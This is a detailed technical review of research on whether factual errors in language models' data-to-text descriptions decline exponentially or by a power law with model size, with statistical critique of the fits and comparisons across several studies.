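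In practice, the two curves can have different floors, because the floor is estimated separately for each. A slow power law usually needs a lower floor to fit the same points, so it would predict even more improvement from large models. The 70-billion row is an extrapolation for both curves, since Mahapatra and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

If the plateau is real, a model of 3 or 4 billion parameters would be a sensible choice for short descriptions of this kind. At 16 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model takes up 6 gigabytes and a 13-billion-parameter one 26. The larger model would cost more to run without making descriptions much more faithful. Mahapatra and colleagues hope their curves will help people choose the size they need for a given level of consistency, but they warn that the constants don't apply to other datasets or model families. A developer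 would have to fine-tune several sizes and fit a new curve before choosing one.

Mahapatra and Garain's November 2024 scores allow a rough check on the plateau, since their models were also fine-tuned with QLoRA and decoded with nucleus sampling. On WebNLG, BLOOM's inconsistency, measured by AlignScore, was 0.390 at 1.1 billion parameters, 0.249 at 3 billion and 0.220 at 7 billion. An exponential through these points has a β of about −0.9, well within the reported range. Three points determine a curve with three constants, so this fit doesn't test whether the decline is exponential, but β could easily have fallen outside that range. Llama 2's scores barely changed between 7 and 13 billion parameters on E2E and WebNLG, as we'd expect from a plateau, although they rose by a few percent on ViGGO and WikiTableText.

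The plateau at 3 to 4 billion parameters doesn't hold for every family and dataset. OPT's inconsistency on WebNLG was 0.224 at 2.7 billion parameters, 0.212 at 6.7 billion and 0.185 at 13 billion, so most of the improvement came after the plateau should have begun. Even at the slowest reported rate, an exponential would need a C of about 1.5 to fall by 0.027 between 6.7 and 13 billion, and that is more than the entire range of the score. This is a single measurement and may be partly noise.

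Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also found diminishing returns when models answered questions about tables. Among Qwen models trained with rewards for supported reasoning steps, faithfulness rose about three times as much from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters as from 3 to 7 billion. They recommend the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for people with limited hardware because it offers the most faithfulness for its size. Their Llama models reached a similar level only at 8 billion parameters. They suggest the gap may come from different pretraining data or from Qwen's larger vocabulary, which could help it write answers in the required structured format.

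The Llama results don't look like exponential decay toward a floor. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.520 at 1 billion parameters to 0.265 at 3 billion and 0.028 at 8 billion. If each added billion had kept removing the same fraction as between 1 and 3 billion, with no floor, the shortfall at 8 billion would have been 0.049, higher than the observed 0.028. A floor would make the predicted value higher still. The extra training may have worked better on the larger model, so these results don't isolate the effect of size, but they show that the useful size can depend on the model family and the training method.

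A plateau in the scores also may not be a limit on what models can do. Some of the remaining measured error may come from random sampling and from reference texts that don't match the data, so cleaner training data, a different decoding rule or a better scoring method might reduce it when more parameters would not.

### What the journal version adds

The February paper had three acknowledged gaps. It used only QLoRA, relied entirely on automatic scores and offered no theoretical reason to expect an exponential. Mahapatra and colleagues published an extended version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025 that addresses all three. It raises the number of model families from three to six, keeps the same number of datasets and names the three-stage test VaCScal.

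The extended study also uses full fine-tuning and prefix-tuning. Prefix-tuning leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a short series of vectors that the model processes before the input. Mahapatra and colleagues report that the exponential result holds throughout their analysis. This makes it less likely that QLoRA produced the pattern, for example by limiting how much the larger models could learn from the training examples.

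They also include human evaluation. If people checking descriptions against the source found the same curve, the decline would be harder to attribute to the scoring programs. But the shape of the decline is much harder to establish than its direction. Near the curve's floor, successive models may differ by only a percentage point or two, and detecting such differences takes thousands of judgements per model.

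The journal version also examines computing power and the amount of fine-tuning data, and reports exponential decline with both. The result for computing power may largely repeat the one for model size, because the computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If every model in a family trains on the same examples for the same number of passes, doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computing power, so a curve that is exponential in size is also exponential in computing power.

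The amount of training data is a separate factor. Suppose inconsistency declines exponentially with it, and the first 2,000 examples halve the part that more data can remove. An eighth of that part would be left after 6,000 examples, slightly fewer than ViGGO contains, and about a thousandth after 20,000. Most of the 70,000 pairs in DART would then add almost nothing to factual consistency, though they might still improve style or coverage. Under a power law, the later examples would remain more useful.

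## Does the evidence establish an exponential curve?

An exponential can fit the scores of a few models better than a power law without being the true curve. Mahapatra and colleagues fitted each curve's three constants to only eight points for Pythia, six for OPT and five for BLOOM. That leaves five, three and two degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways the points can deviate from the curve. Cross-validation leaves even fewer. With one BLOOM model held out, the three constants are fitted to four points, and curves of many different shapes can pass close to four points.

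Each point also has a lot of influence on the fitted curve. The February 2025 preprint fits the curves by minimising the Huber loss with its threshold δ set to 1, and describes this method as robust. Huber loss penalises errors less heavily than squared error only when they are larger than δ. Inconsistency runs from 0 to 1, so a curve that stays in that range never misses by more than δ. In practice the method is therefore ordinary least squares, and one unusual model among five or six can bend the whole curve.

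### Vuong's test with five to eight models

Vuong's test, which is used to choose between the curves, relies on a large-sample approximation. With many points and two equally good curves, its statistic follows a normal distribution, so a two-sided p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a statistic of 2.81. With few points, the standard error of the average log ratio is a rough estimate, so large statistics occur by chance more often. Student's t-distribution accounts for this and can show roughly how much more often.

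| Family | p-value for a statistic of 2.81 | Statistic needed for p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (5 models) | 0.048 | 5.60 |
| OPT (6 models) | 0.038 | 4.77 |
| Pythia (8 models) | 0.026 | 4.03 |
| Large-sample approximation | 0.005 | 2.81 |

The t-distribution is only a rough correction, since it assumes independent values and the log ratios all depend on the same fitted constants. Still, the cut-off that Mahapatra and colleagues chose because it was stringent may in practice be closer to the conventional 0.05. Their tables show which curve fit better but not the test statistics, so readers can't tell which results would hold under a stricter cut-off.

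Mahapatra and colleagues compared the curves across several model families, datasets and scores. The exponential predicted held-out Pythia models better in 60 of 70 comparisons, not counting two sets of nucleus-sampling results that probably contain a copying error. If those comparisons were independent, chance could not plausibly explain this result.

The 60 wins are far from independent. The four scores are calculated from the same texts, and every Pythia result comes from the same eight pretrained models. If the 2.8-billion-parameter model happened to be unusually strong after pretraining, it would probably write better descriptions on all five datasets and bend all 20 curves for a given decoding rule in the same direction. The preprint describes no repeated fine-tuning runs that could help separate luck from the effect of size. The wins are good evidence that the exponential describes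 these eight models better than the power law does, but much weaker evidence about language models in general.

Mahapatra and colleagues also checked the residuals, the gaps between the points and the fitted curve. Both the F-test and Vuong's test assume that the residuals follow a normal distribution, and a Shapiro–Wilk test found no evidence against this. With only five to eight values, however, that test is unlikely to detect anything but a severe departure from normality. It also doesn't check whether the residuals are independent or whether scores are equally noisy at every model size.

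According to the paper's title and abstract, factual inconsistency in data-to-text generation follows an exponential. The researchers are more cautious about the limits of their work, saying that their findings are empirical and that the preference for an exponential may not persist across all datasets or model architectures. This more cautious statement describes the evidence fairly.

### The F-test and the unknown floor

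The F-test, which compares each curve with a flat line, applies to linear models, so Mahapatra and colleagues took logarithms to make the curves linear. For an exponential with a floor D, that gives:

log(y − D) = log C + βx

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, but the left-hand side can't be calculated without D, which is one of the constants being fitted. Taking the logarithm of y alone still gives a curve unless D is zero. The power law has the same problem with its floor, B.

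Logarithms also exaggerate noise near the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.20 and two large models score 0.201 and 0.215. The natural logarithms of their distances from the floor are −6.9 and −4.2. A fall from 0.60 to 0.40 is a much larger change, but it moves the logarithm only from −0.9 to −1.6. For a score of 0.199, the distance is negative and has no logarithm. If models do plateau at the floor, noise should push about half of their scores below it. The preprint doesn't explain how such scores were handled.

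The test is also easier to pass if the floor, D, is counted as known instead of estimated. The share of the variation that a curve must explain then falls from about 95% to 77% for five models, and from 70% to 50% for eight. Even a flawless F-test would establish only that inconsistency changes with size, so both curves can pass it on the same data.

### Another curve that fits almost as well

Vuong's test can show only which of two curves fits better, and this power law can predict impossible values above 1 for very small models. The held-out losses suggest that this flaw greatly increases its error. For Pythia on ViGGO, scored with UniEval-Fact, the power law's average loss was 0.183, against 0.002 for the exponential. Spread evenly over the eight models, a loss of 0.183 would mean missing each one by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. More likely, one prediction was far off, perhaps the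 one for the 70-million-parameter model. The exponential may therefore fit better because its predictions for tiny models are more realistic, which has no bearing on whether large models reach a plateau.

A small change to the power law removes the handicap. Adding a constant to the model size keeps the power-law tail but gives a finite value at size zero. The table compares the invented exponential used earlier with a shifted power law of this kind, where x is again the number of parameters in billions:

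exponential: y = 0.20 + 0.40 × e^(−0.7x)

shifted power law: y = 0.147 + 0.51 / (x + 1.1)

| Parameters | Exponential | Shifted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| 160 million | 0.558 | 0.552 |
| 410 million | 0.500 | 0.485 |
| 1 billion | 0.399 | 0.390 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.350 | 0.351 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.256 | 0.278 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| 12 billion | 0.200 | 0.186 |
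| 70 billion | 0.200 | 0.154 |

At the eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the exponential and the shifted power law never differ by more than 0.022. Both have three constants, so neither is more flexible by that measure. But the exponential has almost reached its floor by 6.9 billion parameters, while the shifted power law still predicts a useful improvement beyond that size.

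The shifted curve doesn't perfectly match the theory that connects errors to loss. Its height above the floor eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/x, faster than the x^(−0.35) expected if errors change roughly in proportion to changes in loss near its lowest level. A smooth relation could produce a tail this steep only if errors became quite insensitive to loss there. But the shifted curve shows that even if an exponential fits better than an ordinary power law, other curves with power-law tails aren't all ruled out.

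### A check with three sizes

The reported rates of decay also make a prediction about how improvement should slow down. At the slowest rate, −0.6 per billion parameters, OPT should improve about ten times as much between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters as between 6.7 and 13 billion:

(e^(−1.62) − e^(−4.02)) / (e^(−4.02) − e^(−7.80)) = 0.180 / 0.0175 ≈ 10

Neither the preprint nor the November 2024 study includes this calculation, but the earlier study reports the scores needed for it. On WebNLG, the AlignScore inconsistency that Mahapatra and Garain measured for these three models fell less on the first step (0.012) than on the second (0.027).

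An ordinary power law doesn't predict this either, because even a very shallow one would make the first drop at least 1.37 times as large as the second. Exponential and power-law curves both flatten as models grow, but OPT's decline steepened from 0.0030 to 0.0043 per billion parameters. An exponential that decays much more slowly is nearly a straight line over this range and would fit these scores better than any power law. The three points are therefore evidence against an early plateau, but not against the exponential formula itself.

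The strength of that evidence depends on the noise in the scores. If each score has a standard error of 0.01, the observed drops are about 1.7 standard errors from the ten-to-one ratio, which could easily be chance. If the standard error is 0.005, they are about 3.5 away, which would be hard to dismiss. The preprint's six-model fit favoured the exponential for OPT on WebNLG, measured by AlignScore, but its typical held-out error was about 0.016, which is larger than the first drop.

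SummaC-Conv scores from the November study allow a broader version of the check. The next table averages the gains over all five datasets and compares them with each curve's predictions. A ratio above 1 means the first step brought the larger gain.

| | OPT (2.7 → 6.7 → 13 billion) | BLOOM (1.1 → 3 → 7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, first step | 0.0019 | 0.0332 |
| Average gain, second step | 0.0116 | 0.0053 |
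| Observed ratio of first gain to second | 0.17 | 6.2 |
| Ratio for an exponential with β = −0.6 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Ratio for an exponential with β = −1.8 | Over 1,300 | 30 |
| Ratio for a power law with α = −0.35 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The BLOOM models gained six times as much on the first step as on the second, which matches an exponential with a rate of about −1, well within the reported range. A power law would need an exponent of about −1.75 to match it. The OPT models showed the opposite pattern, gaining six times as much on the second step as on the first, which none of the curves predicts.

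Averaging over datasets reduces the noise from individual tests, but it doesn't remove chance differences between pretrained models. If OPT's 6.7-billion-parameter version were unusually weak, this pattern could appear on every dataset. The pattern also depends on the score used. On WebNLG, OPT's named-entity overlap rose from 0.539 to 0.555 with the first increase in model size and then stayed the same, which is consistent with an early plateau. Three noisy points per family can cast doubt on a plateau at 3 to 4 billion parameters for OPT, but they can't identify the curve.

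### Probable errors in the preprint's tables

Some of the held-out losses in the preprint are almost certainly wrong. Its results for Pythia under nucleus sampling are nearly identical for AlignScore and QAFactEval, two programs that work in very different ways.

| Dataset | Exponential, AlignScore | Exponential, QAFactEval | Power law, AlignScore | Power law, QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 0.00189 | 0.00189 | 0.00147 | 0.0147 |
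| ViGGO | 0.00220 | 0.00220 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| WebNLG | 0.00186 | 0.00186 | 0.00574 | 0.00574 |
| WikiTableText | 0.00270 | 0.00270 | 0.0183 | 0.0183 |

Seven of the eight pairs agree to three digits, and the eighth differs only by a factor of ten. The most likely explanation is that someone copied one set of results into both tables and mistyped an exponent. The power law predicts better than the exponential on DART if its loss is 0.00147, but much worse if its loss is 0.0147. So at least one of the two scores has no trustworthy held-out results for Pythia, the family that provides the best evidence for the exponential.

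Other mistakes are less important. The text mentions six BLOOM models, but the list contains only five. The list also gives the smallest model's size as 0.56 million parameters instead of 560 million. The text describes the QAFactEval losses as low, although for OPT on E2E the exponential's loss is 12.8 and the power law's is 0.00028.

These errors don't overturn the result for Pythia. The numbers in the SummaC-Conv and UniEval-Fact tables differ, and both sets favour the exponential. In the journal version, Mahapatra and colleagues reached the same conclusion with six model families and three fine-tuning methods. These results make a copying error an unlikely explanation for the overall finding, but they don't correct the affected comparisons.

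### Is there a theoretical reason to expect an exponential?

In the journal version, Mahapatra and colleagues add a mathematical rationale for expecting exponential decay "under typical D2T [data-to-text] conditions". A smooth relation between errors and loss would give errors a power-law tail. Exponential decay would therefore require either that errors disappear at some kind of threshold or that loss on the fine-tuned task follow a different curve.

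A simple model shows how much a threshold would have to do. Suppose a model using greedy decoding must choose between "city" and "riverside", and the correct probabilities differ by a gap m. The model's estimate of the gap contains a random error with variance σ². It writes the wrong word when that error is large enough to reverse the order of the two. For normally distributed errors and a gap that is large compared with σ, the chance of this falls roughly as:

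exp(−m² / (2σ²))

If σ² shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of parameters, the error rate falls exponentially with size. This would justify the fitted curve. But near its lowest level, excess loss is roughly proportional to σ², and on general text the part of the loss that depends on size shrinks only as N^(−0.35). If fine-tuned models follow the same rule, the error rate falls as:

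exp(−c × N^0.35)

This decline is much slower than an exponential one. Suppose both curves start at 100% of the removable errors and leave 50% at 1 billion parameters. The exponential leaves 6% at 4 billion and 0.02% at 12 billion, while the slower curve leaves 32% and 19%. So even if every fact has a clear threshold, errors don't fall exponentially with model size unless the model's estimates also improve much faster than general loss suggests. The calculation uses the same gap for every fact, and any facts with a gap close to zero would slow the decline further.

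The results for different decoding rules don't fit a threshold explanation well. Thresholds matter most under greedy decoding, since nucleus sampling can still pick a wrong word after the right one has become the most probable. If thresholds produced the exponential, it should therefore be clearest under greedy decoding. Yet for OPT, the exponential beat the power law in 12 of 20 held-out comparisons under greedy decoding and in at least 14 of 20 under nucleus sampling. On E2E, OPT's inconsistency even rose with size under greedy decoding. Another mechanism is still possible, but a convincing theory would have to explain why the decline is more regular under random sampling.

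### How to separate the curves

Testing models above 13 billion parameters would be the most direct way to find out. In the invented example, the exponential predicts no measurable improvement between 12 and 70 billion parameters, while the shifted power law predicts a fall of 0.032. Researchers wouldn't need to pretrain new models, since OPT also comes in 30- and 66-billion-parameter versions and BLOOM in a 176-billion-parameter one. They could fit several curves to the results for models up to 13 billion parameters, publish the predictions and then measure the larger models. This would test the plateau itself, whereas ordinary cross-validation mixes that test with predictions for small and medium-sized models.

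Repeated training runs would show whether a difference of this size is real. Suppose that scores from repeated fine-tuning of the same model have a standard deviation of 0.01. With one run at each size, the difference between two models has a standard error of 0.014, so a fall of 0.032 is only about 2.3 standard errors. With five runs at each size, the standard error drops to 0.006 and the same fall is about five standard errors. But repeating the fine-tuning doesn't average out chance differences from pretraining. That requires several pretrained models of the same size, or at least many more model families.

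Researchers should also report an interval for each fitted constant and publish the score from every run. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 models and still published inaccurate constants for their loss formula. Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from a chart to discover the errors. A fit to five or six models is more prone to such errors, since several combinations of floor and decay rate may fit almost equally well.

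Researchers could use simulation instead of the large-sample approximation in Vuong's test. They would generate artificial scores from a fitted power law, using the real model sizes and the noise measured in repeated runs, and put them through all three stages thousands of times. If the procedure selected the exponential in more than 0.5% of trials, its cut-off would be too lenient. Repeating this with a shifted power law would show how often the procedure indicates a plateau when the decline is slow but continuing.

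## Does size help when models are prompted instead of fine-tuned?

A fine-tuned model learns from thousands of examples what a description should contain. A prompted model gets only the data and an instruction, sometimes with a few examples. Training on a dataset's reference texts is one way fine-tuned models learn to add details the source lacks, and prompting avoids this training. But a prompted model has to infer from the instruction how to read the data and what to leave out.

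An early test with human annotators, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found no steady benefit from size. Models wrote descriptions of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from the review site Yelp. Each business's record was in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values, and included details such as parking, Wi-Fi and reservations, plus up to three customer reviews. The prompt asked for an objective overview of 100 to 200 words and told the model not to make up information. Two annotators read each description and marked every span (a run of words) that contradicted the record or had no support in it. For example, the smallest Llama 2 model wrote that a restaurant had "free WiFi" when the record gave "no" for Wi-Fi. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reprints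 that record.

Niu and colleagues also had the models answer everyday questions from three passages and summarise news articles. The table gives the share of texts with at least one unsupported span for the three Llama 2 chat models.

| Parameters | Descriptions of businesses | Spans per description | Answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 888 (86%) | 1.72 | 52% | 46% |
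| 13 billion | 983 (95%) | 2.71 | 40% | 31% |
| 70 billion | 863 (84%) | 1.78 | 32% | 22% |

Errors fell steadily with size in answers and summaries, but not in descriptions of data. In those descriptions, errors rose by 9 percentage points between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. That is about seven standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The largest model's error rate was 2.4 points lower than the smallest's, a difference of 1.5 standard errors that could easily be chance.

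The 13-billion-parameter model did badly partly because it wrote more. It averaged 1.53 unsupported spans per hundred words, compared with 1.27 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.15 for the 70-billion one. These rates imply that its descriptions were about 30% longer than the smallest model's, which accounts for more than half of its extra errors per text. The largest model made the fewest errors per hundred words, but only 9% fewer than the smallest, despite being ten times the size. In summaries, it made 55% fewer.

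Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors in descriptions to inconsistent handling of JSON, especially times and attributes. That helps explain why descriptions had more errors than answers or summaries, but not why size helped so little. Some models repeatedly treated null, which means the information is missing, as "no", so a bar with null for outdoor seating became a bar without outdoor seating. The annotators marked such claims as unsupported. Without those spans, the three Llama 2 models average 1.50, 2.29 and 1.51 errors per description, which is the same pattern as when they are included.

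The 70-billion-parameter model may have been at a disadvantage, because Niu and colleagues used a version with its parameters compressed to 4 bits each, which can make a model less accurate. The model still did best in the other two tasks, though, so compression would have to be especially harmful for reading structured data to explain the result. Each model also generated only one text per record and, as Dubanowska and colleagues point out, sampled its words partly at random.

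OpenAI's models made far fewer errors. GPT-3.5 had at least one unsupported span in 272 descriptions (26%) and GPT-4 in 290 (28%). They averaged 0.37 and 0.34 unsupported spans per description, respectively. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes. Which of the two did better depends heavily on the rule about null. That rule accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without those spans, GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5 (145 versus 315).

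### Size within newer model families

Among newer models, larger ones usually do better than smaller ones from the same family. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested nine models that anyone can download. They converted questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into 2,847 sets of one to nine triples. Using greedy decoding, each model described every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, producing 11,388 descriptions per model. Another language model, Kimi K3, scored each description from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the triples.

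| Model | All descriptions | One triple | Four to nine triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.96 | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.93 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.90 | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.84 | 4.93 | 4.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.77 | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.46 | 4.67 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.05 |
| Tiny Aya 3.35B | 3.66 | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.25 |

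The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, except for Llama 4 Scout. Only two families appear here in more than one size. Gemma 4's score rose a lot with size, from 4.12 to 4.46 to 4.94, while Qwen3.5's rose only from 4.84 to 4.90. Qwen3.5 122B is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses about 10 billion, roughly as many as the 9-billion-parameter model, so it is much larger only in total parameters.

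Much of the apparent benefit of size comes from language skill. Kochelka and colleagues divided the models into large (GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 122B), small (Gemma 4 E2B, Tiny Aya and Qwen3 1.7B) and medium (the other four). In English, the small models averaged 4.70 and the large ones 4.97. In Upper Sorbian, the small models averaged 1.43 and the large ones 4.85. The small models scored so low because they often failed to write in Upper Sorbian, and the judge gave the lowest score to any text in the wrong language. Upper Sorbian accounts for almost three quarters of the overall gap between the small and large models.

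The faithfulness score also counts omissions, but the judge's error labels show roughly how often models added something unsupported. Kimi K3 labelled such additions in under 1% of descriptions from large models, 1% to 2% from medium ones and 4% to 13% from small ones, depending on the kind of input. With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 3% to 11% for large models, 7% to 15% for medium ones and 13% to 16% for small ones. Larger models added less according to both judges, but the size of the difference varied widely between them.

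*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) compares three sizes of Qwen3 on data from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It includes both prompted models and versions fine-tuned on WebNLG. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the errors, which are given per text.

| Qwen3 model | Incorrect facts | Statements that can't be checked | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
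| 1.7B, prompted | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 8B, prompted | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 32B, prompted | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 32B, fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Total errors fell with size in both the prompted and the fine-tuned models. But in the prompted models, incorrect and uncheckable statements, the two types closest to unsupported ones, fell from 0.58 per text to 0.25 at 8 billion parameters, then rose to 0.39 at 32 billion. The drop in total errors between those two sizes came from other kinds of error. Fine-tuning sharply reduced uncheckable statements at every size but increased incorrect facts in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. So even within one model family, the effect of size depends on which errors are counted and how the model learned the task.

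Size made a bigger difference when models had to draw conclusions from a table instead of restating it. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, gave models 100 artificial tables of 15 rows and asked for 20 statements about each, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". This requires finding the people over 70 and counting how many are in either group. People checked the statements for 30 tables per model and judged 56% true for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 75% for the version with 70 billion. For GPT-OSS, the share rose from 92% at 20 billion to 96.5% at 120 billion.

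In each family, the larger model made about half as many errors as the smaller one. Mahapatra and colleagues' fitted curves for fine-tuned models level off at around 3 to 4 billion parameters, but on this task errors evidently keep falling well beyond that size. This may be because the task requires counting, while describing a single restaurant does not.

Eida and colleagues also checked every statement automatically, using a program written by the model under test. This check exaggerated the benefit of size for Llama 3.1, whose measured accuracy rose from 49% to 71%. In the sample that people checked, the programs wrongly rejected 172 true statements and wrongly accepted only 39 false ones, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote the least reliable programs. The results also leave out some tables because a model failed to finish a step. GPT-OSS 20B completed only 78 of the 100 tables, while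 the 120-billion-parameter version completed 95. If the smaller model failed on the harder tables, the results overstate its accuracy.

### Do larger models replace the data with what they remember?

Larger models memorise more facts during training, which could make them less faithful to data that contradict those facts. For example, if a source dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, a model that has never encountered the battle can only copy that year, but one that has memorised the real year, 1620, may write 1620 instead.

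Experiments with question answering give this worry some support. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) put false statements into prompts, for example that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same fact. They tested 31 models on six kinds of fact, and the share of memorised answers tended to rise with model size (rank correlation 0.53). *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports the same trend for question answering and writing code.

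Part of the trend arises because small models recall fewer facts. With no false statement in the prompt, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts correctly, and the 12-billion-parameter model recalled 53%. A small model may repeat the false statement because it has no other answer.

Other factors can matter more than size. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the share of memorised answers from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 95 percentage points by rewording the question. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the share by 21 points on average in the Ministral 3 family, but the corresponding training in Qwen3 lowered it by 13 points. When the false statement came in a fluent passage that elaborated on it, all 31 models relied more on the prompt.

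That last result fits the explanation that *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives for a disagreement between two earlier studies. In a 2021 study, models answered from memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In a later study, models followed a fluent false passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A list of triples has no supporting argument, so in this respect data-to-text generation is closer to the 2021 study.

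Describing triples is safer in another respect, because the model doesn't have to answer a question. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that contradicted their memorised answers and varied the task. The conflict did little harm when models had to copy out a sentence. It did more when they had to answer questions using only the passage, even when explicitly told to ignore their own knowledge. GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the comparison, had the largest drop in performance on the question-answering task, about 31 percentage points when the passage was implausible. Describing triples falls somewhere between these tasks, since the model must rephrase the source but doesn't have to infer anything from it.

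Kochelka and colleagues tested this worry on data-to-text generation. They made 912 counterfactual sets of triples, which swap real names, places and dates for others of the same type, and 912 fictional sets, which use invented names, places and dates, to compare with 1,023 factual sets. The next table compares average faithfulness on the sets that exist in all three versions.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
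|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

Counterfactual data lowered the average score by only 0.05 points. The drop was smallest in the large models (0.02) and largest in the small ones (0.07), the opposite of what was feared.

Even this small drop may come from the judge, Kimi K3. On 648 descriptions that people also scored, it scored descriptions of factual data 0.35 points higher than people did, but descriptions of counterfactual data only 0.16 points higher. The difference between those figures is about four times the drop. It can't be subtracted from the drop, because the sample deliberately included many difficult cases, but the true effect of counterfactual data could well be zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores showed a drop of 0.18, but they agreed less well with people's scores.

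The models didn't always recognise false data, so Kochelka and colleagues also asked each one to classify the triples as factual, counterfactual or fictional. Accuracy ranged from 33–36% in the small models, barely better than guessing, to 52% and 54% in the large ones. The large models were about equally faithful whichever label they chose, scoring 4.94 on data they called factual and 4.92 on data they called counterfactual. The medium models scored slightly higher on data they called counterfactual than on data they called factual.

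Among the small models, Qwen3 1.7B was less faithful to data it called counterfactual than to data it called factual, while Gemma 4 E2B and Tiny Aya were more faithful to it. Averaged together, the three scored 3.44 on data they called counterfactual and 3.88 on data they called factual. None of them could reliably tell true data from false, so their labels are weak evidence about whether memory overrides the source.

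In some cases, a model's memory overrode the source data. Llama 4 Scout dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620 when the data gave 2013. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl because he hadn't been born yet. Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative didn't help. The average score across the nine models changed by only 0.01, and Llama 4 Scout's fell by 0.19.

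This is good evidence that current models usually follow unfamiliar data, but weaker evidence that they do so with famous facts. Kochelka and colleagues chose local knowledge partly because models are less likely to have memorised it, and even the best model classified only 54% of the inputs correctly. A model that never learned the right date can't substitute it for a wrong one. A record that gave the wrong capital for Poland would be a harder test, and no comparison of model sizes has yet used such facts in data-to-text generation.

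Two older results suggest that memory can interfere, though neither is strong. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) had GPT-3.5 describe factual and fictional sets of seven triples. It left out fewer facts from the factual sets, but a larger share of its failures on those sets were contradictions. That comparison is based on only 41 failures. In the Yelp descriptions, annotators labelled unsupported statements that might still be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The count rose from 195 to 260 to 274 as the Llama 2 model got larger, but in answers to questions it fell from 251 to 215 to 168.

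### More facts and longer descriptions

Most datasets in this field require only a sentence or two, and a model that handles three facts well may not handle thirty. In Kochelka and colleagues' results, the average score fell from 4.53 for one triple to 4.36 for four to nine. The largest Gemma 4 model lost almost nothing, while the smaller E4B lost 0.46 points. The difference was smaller for Qwen3.5, which lost 0.14 points at 122 billion parameters and 0.19 at 9 billion. Scores from DeepSeek V4 Pro fell for every model as triples were added, including GPT-OSS 120B, whose scores from Kimi K3 stayed the same.

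A longer description can score lower even if the model states each fact just as accurately, because every added fact is another chance to make an error. Researchers would have to count errors per fact to find out whether adding facts makes the model more likely to get each one wrong.

The Yelp descriptions suggest that errors depend more on the length of the output than on the length of the input. Niu and colleagues split the descriptions into thirds by input length, and the thirds averaged 1.51, 1.48 and 1.49 unsupported spans. Longer descriptions, however, generally contained more errors.

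Osuji, Mille and colleagues (2025) tested much longer inputs in *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences*. They built a dataset of 537 cities and people with 8 to 69 triples each, and used 21 of these, averaging 35 triples, for their evaluation. Three models wrote only in English: Qwen3 32B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in both English and Irish. UCCIX, a version of Llama 2 13B adapted to Irish and then fine-tuned, wrote only in Irish. Osuji and colleagues compared these six models with FORGe, a system that follows hand-written rules, and with texts by a native speaker of both languages.

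Two language models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored every text from 1 to 7. The scores of GPT-4.1, Claude and Qwen3 fell only slightly as the inputs grew, while those of the other models fell more noticeably. Even the best models scored lower on avoiding additions than on avoiding omissions. Avoiding additions was the only criterion on which the human texts and FORGe matched or beat the best models in both languages. In Irish, GPT-4.1 scored below everything except UCCIX on this criterion.

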